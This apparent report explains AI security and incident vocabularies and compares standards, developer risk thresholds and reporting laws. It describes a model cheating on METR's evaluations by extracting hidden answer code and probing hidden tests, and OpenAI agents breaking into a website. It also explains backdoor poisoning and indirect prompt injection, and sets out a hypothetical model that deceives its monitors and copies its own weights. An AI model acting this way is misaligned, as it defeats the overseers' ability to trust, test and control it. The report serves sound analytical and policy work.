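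| System configuration | Model version, temperature, instructions, tools and permissions | A later test might examine what is really a different system |

The effect of repeated attempts follows from a short formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% after ten attempts and about even after 35. After 100 attempts it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The same agent therefore has an attack success rate of 2% per attempt and 87% per target. The shop can use the 2% to estimate how many hostile conversations will cost it money. The 87% is the chance that one determined attacker with time for 100 conversations will succeed. If the shop blocked customers after five failed attempts, that chance would fall to about 10%.

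When a paper gives only an average success rate per attempt, readers can't safely work out how many targets an attacker would eventually breach. Suppose a tester attacks 100 targets 100 times each and succeeds in 2% of all attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success against every target, the tester will succeed at least once against about 87 of them. But if every attempt succeeds against two targets and none succeeds against the other 98, the average is still 2% and the tester breaches only two. The paper would have to list the results for each target to show which of these happened.

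Researchers disagree about the success rule too. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) notes that some researchers consider how severe the violation is and how natural the attack looks, as well as whether it succeeds. This information can be valuable, but it should appear beside the count of wrong payments, because readers can't recover that count from a combined score.

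Identical counting rules do not guarantee a useful result. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn of measurements with low validity, meaning that they do not measure what they are supposed to. For example, if two laboratories both counted an attack as successful whenever the agent failed to apologise, they would learn nothing about lost money.

What counts as one real incident is just as unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as open questions when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the refund agent makes the same mistake with 40 customers in one night, the shop could report one incident or 40.

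### One model with three time horizons

A recent evaluation of an OpenAI model shows how much a scoring rule can matter even when the testers have defined their terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might take five minutes to finish a task that would take a person two hours.

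In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests.

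METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Each way of counting the cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

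METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and says 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

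METR's definition of cheating worked here because the testers could use it to identify the disputed attempts and recalculate the results. But it didn't establish how to score cheating, which depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who needs work done within the rules would count cheating as failure. A security team that wants to know whether an agent could break out of a restricted environment might be more interested in the cheating than in the honest solutions.

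### Do two people give the same answer?

The direct way to test a definition is to give it to two people, have them label the same cases separately, and see how often they agree. The share of matching labels can mislead, though, because people will agree on some cases by chance, especially if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

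It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose that Anna and Ben read 100 of the shop's conversations and mark each as "prompt injection" or "other":

| | Ben: injection | Ben: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: injection | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Anna: other | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 75 = 90 conversations, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Each of them used "injection" for 20% of the conversations. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "injection" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "other" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The expected agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. This counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale, though the band names are only a convention.

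If the two labellers had each marked just five conversations as injections, with no overlap, they would still agree on 90 of the 100, but the expected agreement would be 0.905 and kappa about −0.05. Real attacks are often rare, so a report that gives only the percentage of agreement could hide that the labellers never identified the same attack.

A high kappa shows that people can apply a definition consistently, but someone still has to check that the definition covers the right cases. If a glossary defined prompt injection as any message containing the word "ignore", Anna and Ben would agree perfectly and miss most of the attacks.

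Several teams have run agreement tests on AI incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 incidents in services that run AI models into four categories of cause, including infrastructure failures and operational failures. Two people tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then labelled the incidents, and the team labelled 31 of them a second time as a check. The paper reports about 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. With four categories, 90% agreement would normally give a kappa of no more than about 0.87, so the true agreement was probably a little higher, perhaps 29 of the 31. The rulebook seems to have worked well for engineers who knew these systems.

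*Enhancing reliability* dealt with technical breakdowns, and categories for harm and attacks may be harder to apply. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents, and three of its authors used it to tag five incidents. Their average overlap was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared tags divided by the number of different tags used. This index does not correct for chance, and five incidents is a very small sample. The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders labelled 150 incidents involving children and AI. They agreed acceptably on the kind of harm but only moderately on how the system had failed. A plausible reason is that incident reports usually describe who suffered and how, while the technical cause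 remains a guess.

In most of these studies, the labellers had helped to write the categories or had discussed them beforehand. A harder test would be to give someone new to the categories only the glossary. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) came close to this by giving an outside specialist six definitions and 20 incident descriptions, without examples or discussion. The specialist's labels matched the author's on all 20, a kappa of 1.00. This result is encouraging but weak, because two people who agree only 90% of the time would still match on all 20 cases about one time in eight, and because the specialist had written a paper that the study cites.

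None of these studies asked people to tell prompt injection from jailbreaking. Such a test would be easy to run, and the cases labellers disagreed on would be more useful than the kappa score. If most disagreements concerned leaks of confidential instructions, for example, the glossary's editors would know to clarify how the terms apply to those leaks. Some disagreements would probably remain. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), better definitions and examples reduced the differences between people who labelled AI harms but did not remove them, partly because the labellers had different cultural and personal experiences.

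## Where do existing AI security vocabularies disagree?

Existing vocabularies for AI security use similar names for most attacks, but differ on what some of the names cover. They differ on whether data poisoning includes altering a document that an agent looks up, whether a "resilient" system resists an attack or recovers from one, and whether a failed attack is an incident. Many other differences are only in wording. These three matter more because two companies that carefully follow different documents can run different tests or report different numbers.

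### The main vocabularies

The most general vocabulary is ISO/IEC 22989, a list of AI concepts that ISO published in 2022 with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards. Other bodies borrow from it. For example, it is the source for "machine learning" and "inference" in prEN 18282, a draft European standard titled *Artificial intelligence*. CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, wrote the draft to support the cybersecurity requirements in the EU's AI Act.

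The UK government wrote its code of practice as a starting point for ETSI, which has two relevant documents. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) is a threat ontology, meaning a set of concepts and the relations between them. ETSI started work on the ontology because it saw no common understanding of what an attack on AI is. The other, EN 304 223, contains security requirements, which Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* summarises.

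*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. American and European officials and experts worked together on the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The OECD has proposed definitions for AI incidents. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, explains common terms in a sentence or two each in its *Glossary of Terms*.

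| Vocabulary | Purpose | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | General AI terms for other standards to reuse | Voluntary | 2022 edition, which the European draft of 2026 quotes |
| NIST taxonomy | Classifying attacks on machine learning, and defences | Voluntary, with no legal force | Final since March 2025; NIST published a draft successor in November 2026 |
| ETSI threat ontology | Explaining what an AI threat is and how it differs from threats to other systems | Voluntary | Published in March 2025 |
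| ETSI EN 304 223 | 13 security principles for five phases of a system's life | Voluntary | Published |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | None yet | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| OECD definitions | Making incident reports comparable between countries | Each jurisdiction decides what to cover | Published |
| EU-US list | Supporting cooperation on AI risk | None | Second edition, after a consultation in late 2023 |
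| OWASP glossary | Quick explanations for practitioners | None | Online |

The draft, prEN 18282, could gain the most legal weight. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A definition in that standard could then determine which attacks a company has to consider. The text could still change. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but companies may also apply the standard to systems that are not high-risk.

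The documents also differ in scope. ETSI covers attacks on AI, attacks carried out by AI, and the use of AI for defence. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks on AI that exploit the way models learn from data, and leaves server break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. According to Help Net Security, EN 304 223 applies to systems based on deep neural networks. A simple statistical program for spotting fraud would therefore fall under the NIST taxonomy but not under EN 304 223.

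*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares the coverage of several frameworks on seven points, including agents, supply chains and harmful content. It gives NIST full marks for covering the whole life cycle and "partial" on the other six points. The report, written by Cisco employees, gives Cisco's framework full marks on all seven, so the ranking is hardly impartial. But NIST also describes its own definitions as a starting point and does not claim they are complete.

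Experts from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published 65 AI terms and invited comments for four weeks in 2023 to find out how far people agreed on them. They received 34 contributions, then added 13 terms and amended 24. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. This evidence is weak because people may skip terms that they find unimportant or have never had to apply.

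### Placing an attack in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces content such as text. They then classify attacks by how and when the model learns and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Suppose the shop has a second program that labels receipts as genuine or forged, and regularly retrains it on receipts from customers. For several months, a fraudster submits genuine receipts with a small blue star in one corner. Staff correctly label them as genuine, and the program learns to associate the star with genuine receipts. The fraudster then puts the star on a forgery, and the program accepts it.

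| Axis | Main options | The blue star |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Supervised (from labelled examples), unsupervised, reinforcement and others | Supervised |
| Stage | Training or deployment | The fraudster plants the star in training and uses it in deployment |
| Goal | Disrupting the service (availability), making it give wrong results (integrity), or extracting information (privacy) | Integrity |
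| Capabilities | Control of training data, model, test data or source code; ability to send queries; limits on control of labels | Control of some training data and of the later receipt, but not of the labels |
| Knowledge | White-box (full), black-box (little or none), or grey-box (in between) | Black-box, if the fraudster knows nothing about how the program works |

NIST calls this attack a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021) because the attacker does not control the labels. If the fraudster bribed an employee to label forged receipts with stars as genuine, the attack would be ordinary backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). The distinction is useful to a tester because checking the labels might expose the bribed employee but would not reveal the first attack, in which every label is correct.

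NIST's identifiers let two teams check that they mean the same attack, but NIST can list one attack under several goals. A hidden instruction in a receipt that the refund agent reads is an indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), which NIST lists under three goals. The instruction could make the agent approve a false claim (integrity) or send the fraudster another customer's address (privacy), or it could keep the agent too busy to answer anyone else (availability). Totals counted by goal may therefore be hard to compare with totals counted by technique, so a team that counts by goal should also record the technique.

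The index has no separate heading for jailbreaks, which the previous section distinguished from prompt injection, and its only entry under "misuse" is prompt injection. In June 2025, NIST noted an error on the index's first page, to be fixed in a later version of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy.

### Five terms compared

The next table compares five terms. Some entries are formal definitions, and others show how an organization uses the term. The entries for the World Economic Forum and the security company SentinelOne come from ITPro's 2026 feature *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

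| Term | One meaning | Another | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security | prEN 18282: making an AI system resilient against malicious third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities | Cisco: ensuring accountability, and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use and from attacks on availability and integrity | UK government code: a branch of cybersecurity |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 22989: maintaining the level of performance under any circumstances | NIST: withstanding security and privacy challenges | SentinelOne: avoiding breaches |
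| Resilience | ISO/IEC 22989: returning to operation quickly after an incident | prEN 18282: resisting attempts to alter the system's use, behaviour or performance | World Economic Forum: coping with adversity, withstanding disruption and continuing to adapt |
| Red teaming | OWASP: probing AI systems as an adversary would, to find failures before attackers do | Gekker and colleagues: imitating an attacker of a stated level against an AI company | prEN 18282: one kind of security test, listed separately from adversarial testing |
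| Incident | OECD: an event in which AI causes actual harm | prEN 18282: an event that compromises, or could compromise, a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | OWASP: an event in which an AI system is compromised or manipulated, or causes unintended harm with security consequences |

### Differences in wording

Some differences do not affect testing. prEN 18282 takes its definition of "AI system" from the AI Act but changes "may exhibit adaptiveness" to "can exhibit adaptiveness". Standards bodies use "may" for permission and "can" for possibility, and both definitions cover the same systems.

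"Privacy" and "confidentiality" are nearly as easy to convert. Vassilev and colleagues explain that cybersecurity specialists usually say "confidentiality", whereas researchers who study attacks on machine learning use "privacy" for both leaks of training data and theft of the model. The European draft calls both of these confidentiality attacks. A tester would do the same work under either name, but a manager who reads "privacy attack" might assume that customers' personal data has leaked when the attacker has only copied part of a model.

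The draft also accepts five names for stealing a model, including "model theft" and "model extraction attack". This is untidy but harmless, because the draft defines all five the same way.

### Differences that change the tests

The vocabularies disagree more seriously about data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues define it as happening in training, and the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council also limits it to changes in training data. The definition in prEN 18282 extends to data that a finished system uses or looks up while running.

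If an intruder edits the refund policy that the shop's agent consults, raising the limit from £100 to £1,000, this is data poisoning by the European definition but not by the other two. A company that had checked only its training data could truthfully say it had tested for data poisoning in NIST's sense, but it would not have covered everything the European draft means by the term.

The draft is also inconsistent. Its statement of scope describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training dataset, but its definition also covers data that the system looks up later. The definition therefore overlaps with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the system retrieves. One of its notes equates data poisoning with "data manipulation" in ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software, where the phrase means ordinary processing of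 data. CEN/CLC/JTC 21 still has time to correct these points.

The vocabularies also seem to differ in scope on model theft. Under the European draft, an intruder who copies the weights file from a server has committed model theft, because the definition expressly includes direct access. This would probably fall outside NIST's taxonomy, as a matter for conventional cybersecurity. A company that used only NIST's list might test whether outsiders can reconstruct its model by sending thousands of queries, but forget to test who can download the weights file.

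Definitions of deceptive inputs differ as well. prEN 18282 requires an adversarial example to differ slightly from a typical input, so it covers a forged receipt with a few altered pixels but not one that the fraudster invented from scratch. OWASP's definition of an adversarial attack doesn't require a small change, but it does require the attacker to want a specific wrong output, so it excludes someone who only wants the refund agent to produce nonsense. A tester who followed either definition strictly would leave out inputs that could cost the shop money.

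The draft also breaks the previous section's rule that the definition of an attack should not require success. It defines "attack" as an attempt, but "model evasion" as an attack in which the attacker "is able to alter correct behaviour". If a tester sends the receipt checker 100 altered receipts and 12 get through, there have been 100 attacks but only 12 model evasions. Replacing "is able to" with "tries to" would solve the problem.

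Sources differ on what "AI security" covers. Chang and colleagues include accountability, so by their definition an agent that keeps no record of its actions has a security weakness even if nobody attacks it. The European definition concerns malicious third parties. It is unclear whether these include a dishonest employee who tampers with the model, and a company could use that ambiguity as a reason not to test for it.

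The vocabularies disagree about who counts as an "operator", which affects who has to do the testing. The British code distinguishes developers from operators, but in prEN 18282, as in the AI Act, "operator" includes a system's developer, its distributor and the organisation that uses it. If a shop uses an AI system and a contract makes "the operator" responsible for security tests, that could mean the shop alone or the shop and its software supplier.

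### Robustness and resilience

ISO/IEC 22989 distinguishes fairly clearly between robustness, which is maintaining performance, and resilience, which is recovering quickly after an incident. To test robustness, the shop could send the agent blurred receipts and see whether its decisions get worse. To test resilience, it could take the order records offline, restore them, and measure how long the agent then takes to work correctly again.

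Nobody can test performance "under any circumstances", so a test report has to state which circumstances the testers tried. The European draft uses "resilient" for a system that resists attack, which is close to what NIST calls "robust". If a supplier advertises a "resilient" agent, the buyer would have to ask whether the supplier measured its recovery time or its resistance to attack.

ITPro asked more than 50 experts what "AI resilience" means and found that the answer usually depended on their field. Backup specialists think of restoring a system after an agent has damaged or deleted something. Security teams treat an agent as a new kind of identity, much like an employee with an account and permissions. Governance teams want evidence they can show regulators, and infrastructure teams want to avoid depending on a single model.

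These meanings would lead to four different tests of the refund agent, and an agent might pass one and fail the other three. The shop could delete an order record and time its restoration, or check whether somebody could use the agent's account to open payroll files. It could pick a refund from last month and see whether the records show why the agent paid it. It could also switch off the model and see whether customers still get their refunds.

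ITPro's article illustrates the disagreement but does not give the number of experts who favoured each meaning, and many of those it quotes work for companies that sell security or recovery products. Some of the experts moved towards a common view that a business should assume an agent will eventually misbehave and prepare to limit the damage. Tim Freestone of the software company Kiteworks reduces this to whether a business can detect the problem, contain it and afterwards prove what happened, each of which a tester could check.

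### What counts as an incident

The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system causes actual harm, and a hazard if the system could cause harm. Under prEN 18282, an event that could have adverse consequences for cybersecurity is already an incident.

Suppose that in one month, attackers trick the refund agent into paying two false claims. In 30 other cases, they trick the agent into requesting the payment, but the payment service blocks it. The agent also pays five customers twice by mistake, without any attack.

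The shop had seven incidents and 30 hazards under the OECD's definition, provided that the country counts the shop's losses as harm. It had at least 32 incidents under the European definition. The five mistakes might also count, for a total of 37, because the draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness" and does not require an attacker. OWASP would also count the 32 cases of manipulation, but it would count the five mistakes only if they had "security consequences", a term the glossary does not explain.

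If two shops define "incident" differently, a regulator who receives a report of seven incidents from one and 37 from the other might investigate the wrong shop. Shops can avoid this by recording, for each event, whether anybody attacked the system, whether the attack changed what the agent did, and whether anyone suffered harm. They could then count incidents under a definition based on any of the three.

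### From "AI" to "SI"

The latest change in vocabulary came on 9 November 2026, when NIST published a draft successor to its taxonomy, Special Publication 2400-102, and invited comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them. The 2025 edition covered agent security in less than a page.

The draft by Hamin and colleagues (2026), also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, has nearly the same abstract as the 2025 edition but replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

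President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* contains the full text. The official explanation is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the old term came into use, and that the new one better expresses their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The newspaper adds that the change is meant to improve public opinion of AI. *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026) reports that NIST has said on its website that it is updating its communications because of the order.

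For now, the order changes only the name, because it gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The refund agent and the much simpler receipt checker are therefore called AI systems in the EU and SI systems in US government reports.

ISO and EU documents still use the term "AI". So does NIST's 2025 taxonomy, because the order does not require agencies to rewrite older documents. NIST's page, now titled *Super intelligence*, still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework", from which the 2025 taxonomy took its concepts of security, resilience and robustness. In *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis, Dickey warns that organisations will have to work with both terms, which may be interchangeable in some legal or practical contexts but not in others.

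The new name, "SI system", makes an existing mismatch between the American and EU definitions harder to see. The definition in American law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The EU's definition also includes content among the outputs and allows for implicit objectives. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council had reduced this difference by choosing a definition very close to the EU's. Readers who want to connect "SI system" with the European term now have to consult the American statute first.

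The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities of advanced systems. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable models, the receipt checker would still be an AI system under ISO's and the EU's definitions but would no longer be an SI system, so the two abbreviations would no longer be interchangeable.

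Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out that scientists already use the term for AI that surpasses humans at every conceivable task, a level today's systems have not reached. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new name "more aspirational than accurate". Readers outside the United States could mistake a NIST report on attacks against "SI systems" for a study of hypothetical future machines.

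Editors of other glossaries can reduce confusion by listing "SI system" as a synonym for "AI system". They can add that the term applies to US federal documents since September 2026, and that the entry needs checking if Congress changes the definition. NIST could help by keeping the identifiers from its 2025 edition. A European tester who looked up NISTAML.015 would then still find indirect prompt injection, whichever term the report used for the system under attack.

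## Why is it hard for AI developers to agree on terms?

AI developers find it hard to agree on terms partly because definitions can determine what they have to do. If OpenAI classifies a model as "Critical", it has to protect the model even during development. If a developer has a "critical safety incident" as defined by California law, it usually has 15 days to report it to the state. Companies therefore write definitions to suit their own models, worries and legal duties. Better communication would remove some differences, but others reflect disagreement about which dangers matter.

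### How three developers define a dangerous model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a policy with thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. The levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. But OpenAI was still using these levels on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity.

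Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems (those with aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, call the first two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, but the policy does not use these labels.

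Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons should be relatively easy to compare, because all three companies have them. The OpenAI entries below use the wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators. Its Tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Tracked level: helps people with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
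| Higher threshold | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | CB-2: gives a well-resourced team the skills of a world-leading specialist in new weapons | Critical level: helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Compared with | The tools of 2021 (for High) | The best AI models of 2023 (for CB-2) | A world without generative AI |

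The rows look as if they match, but three imaginary models show that they do not.

| Imaginary model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a student make a known toxin that could kill a few people | High | Below CB-1 | Perhaps the tracked level |
| Runs laboratory equipment and produces a known, regulated pathogen by itself | Critical | CB-1 at most | Depends on who could afford the equipment |
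| Gives a team with millions of dollars the expertise for a new weapon | Probably Critical | CB-2 | Depends on whether the team counts as "medium resourced" |

CB-1 also covers some models that High does not. A model that helped someone steal and release an existing weapon could reach CB-1 but would not be High, because nobody would have created anything. Google's levels measure expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do. A model below Google's threshold could therefore cross it without changing, if more people were willing to attempt attacks.

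Developers' risk levels for cybersecurity cannot be compared. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classes a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Google defines its one critical level for cyberattacks by expected harm. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its policy, so a customer who read that Astra was Critical could not look up the equivalent rating for an Anthropic model.

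Companies also need a rule for cases where they are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical. It has treated earlier models as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level and gives any model that reaches it a closer assessment. Two companies with the same definition and the same test results could therefore make different announcements.

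Even one company's wording can vary. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described its High level as including meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins. OpenAI's Tier 2 requires a model to remove bottlenecks that stop small groups from attacking on a larger scale. A model that helped one skilled attacker break in might meet the first description but not the second.

### Different problems and different incentives

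These definitions differ partly because people from different professions write them to solve different problems. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all worry that people could lose control of a model. Google asks whether a model is stealthy enough, and understands its own situation well enough, that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control. Anthropic also considers where the model works and how much people rely on it. A model that runs much of Anthropic's research might cross the threshold, while the same model paying refunds in the online shop would not. OpenAI uses language from Californian law to include conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A machine-learning researcher, a security manager and a lawyer might each find a different one of these definitions natural.

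The same thing happens inside a company. OpenAI's incident response plan has its own definitions, which suit staff who have to act quickly. After staff classify an event, OpenAI checks separately whether the law requires a report.

Legal incentives also keep the vocabularies different. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk partly by the scale of harm from a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic explicitly declines to use this definition in its policy and addresses the statute elsewhere. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that caused $2 billion in damage could therefore meet California's definition without meeting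 Anthropic's.

OpenAI separates its documents in a similar way. A company may do this for an innocent reason, such as preparing for dangers that the law doesn't cover. Separate documents also let the company rewrite a voluntary promise without changing its legal commitments, but they can confuse readers. In its document for regulators, OpenAI lists risks of more than 50 "fatalities", although California's threshold also counts serious injuries. The list is not exhaustive, so OpenAI may still cover injuries, but a reader could easily conclude that the legal threshold is higher than it is.

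Strict definitions can also be expensive. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company that adopted a strict definition alone would have such costs when its competitors did not, and all three policies allow for this. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google considers what other public models can already do when it decides whether a release adds much risk. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry because it will not commit to following those recommendations on its own. This is good evidence that competition affects what companies promise, but weaker evidence that it affects how they word their definitions.

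### Fast change and real disagreement

The technology has changed faster than people can write definitions for it. Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in September 2023, but they can now run code and use computers. The policy has since gone through nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists four versions of its framework since May 2024.

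Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to write one definition. In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers told Anthropic that the wording needed clarifying. It could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic specified the rate of progress in an April revision.

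The difference between the two readings is large. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so AI would have to produce that much in one year to double the rate of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve far less, because progress also depends on computing power.

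In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again. It decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it made research much faster but other obstacles grew, so that overall progress did not speed up. It admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic had full control of the text and still needed three attempts in less than five months, so a committee of competing companies would probably need longer.

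Clearer writing will not settle every difference, because companies can agree on what "manipulation" means and still disagree about whether to test for it. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and chose to handle it through product rules and misuse investigations. Google has a critical level for harmful manipulation, though it calls the level exploratory, and Anthropic has no such level. OpenAI does include manipulation in its document for regulators, but without tiers, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

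Developers also disagree about safeguards for models that the public cannot yet use. For misuse risks, Google requires its deployment safeguards only when outsiders get access to the model, although it protects the weights earlier. OpenAI wants safeguards for Critical models throughout development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) supports this partly by citing the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into a website for sharing AI models.

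### Who has to report an incident, and when?

Laws can force companies to use common definitions, but lawmakers do not always choose the same ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring its definitions close to California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

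| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Events that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law; also serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | Stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, if somebody dies or is injured; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Closely follows California's list |
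| Who receives the report | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

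Suppose a developer has signed the EU code and sells its model in Europe. Its revenue is over $500 million a year, and it used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train the model, so both state laws cover it. On Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has deceived the company's monitoring software during ordinary work and copied its own weights to a rented server. They realise at once what has happened, and nobody is hurt.

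The developer must report to New York by Thursday 4 March, to the European AI Office by Saturday 6 March and to California by Tuesday 16 March. The two American reports are required only if the developer judges that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it honestly concludes that it doesn't, it must still report to the European AI Office, because the code covers a model that copies its own weights whether or not anyone is deceived.

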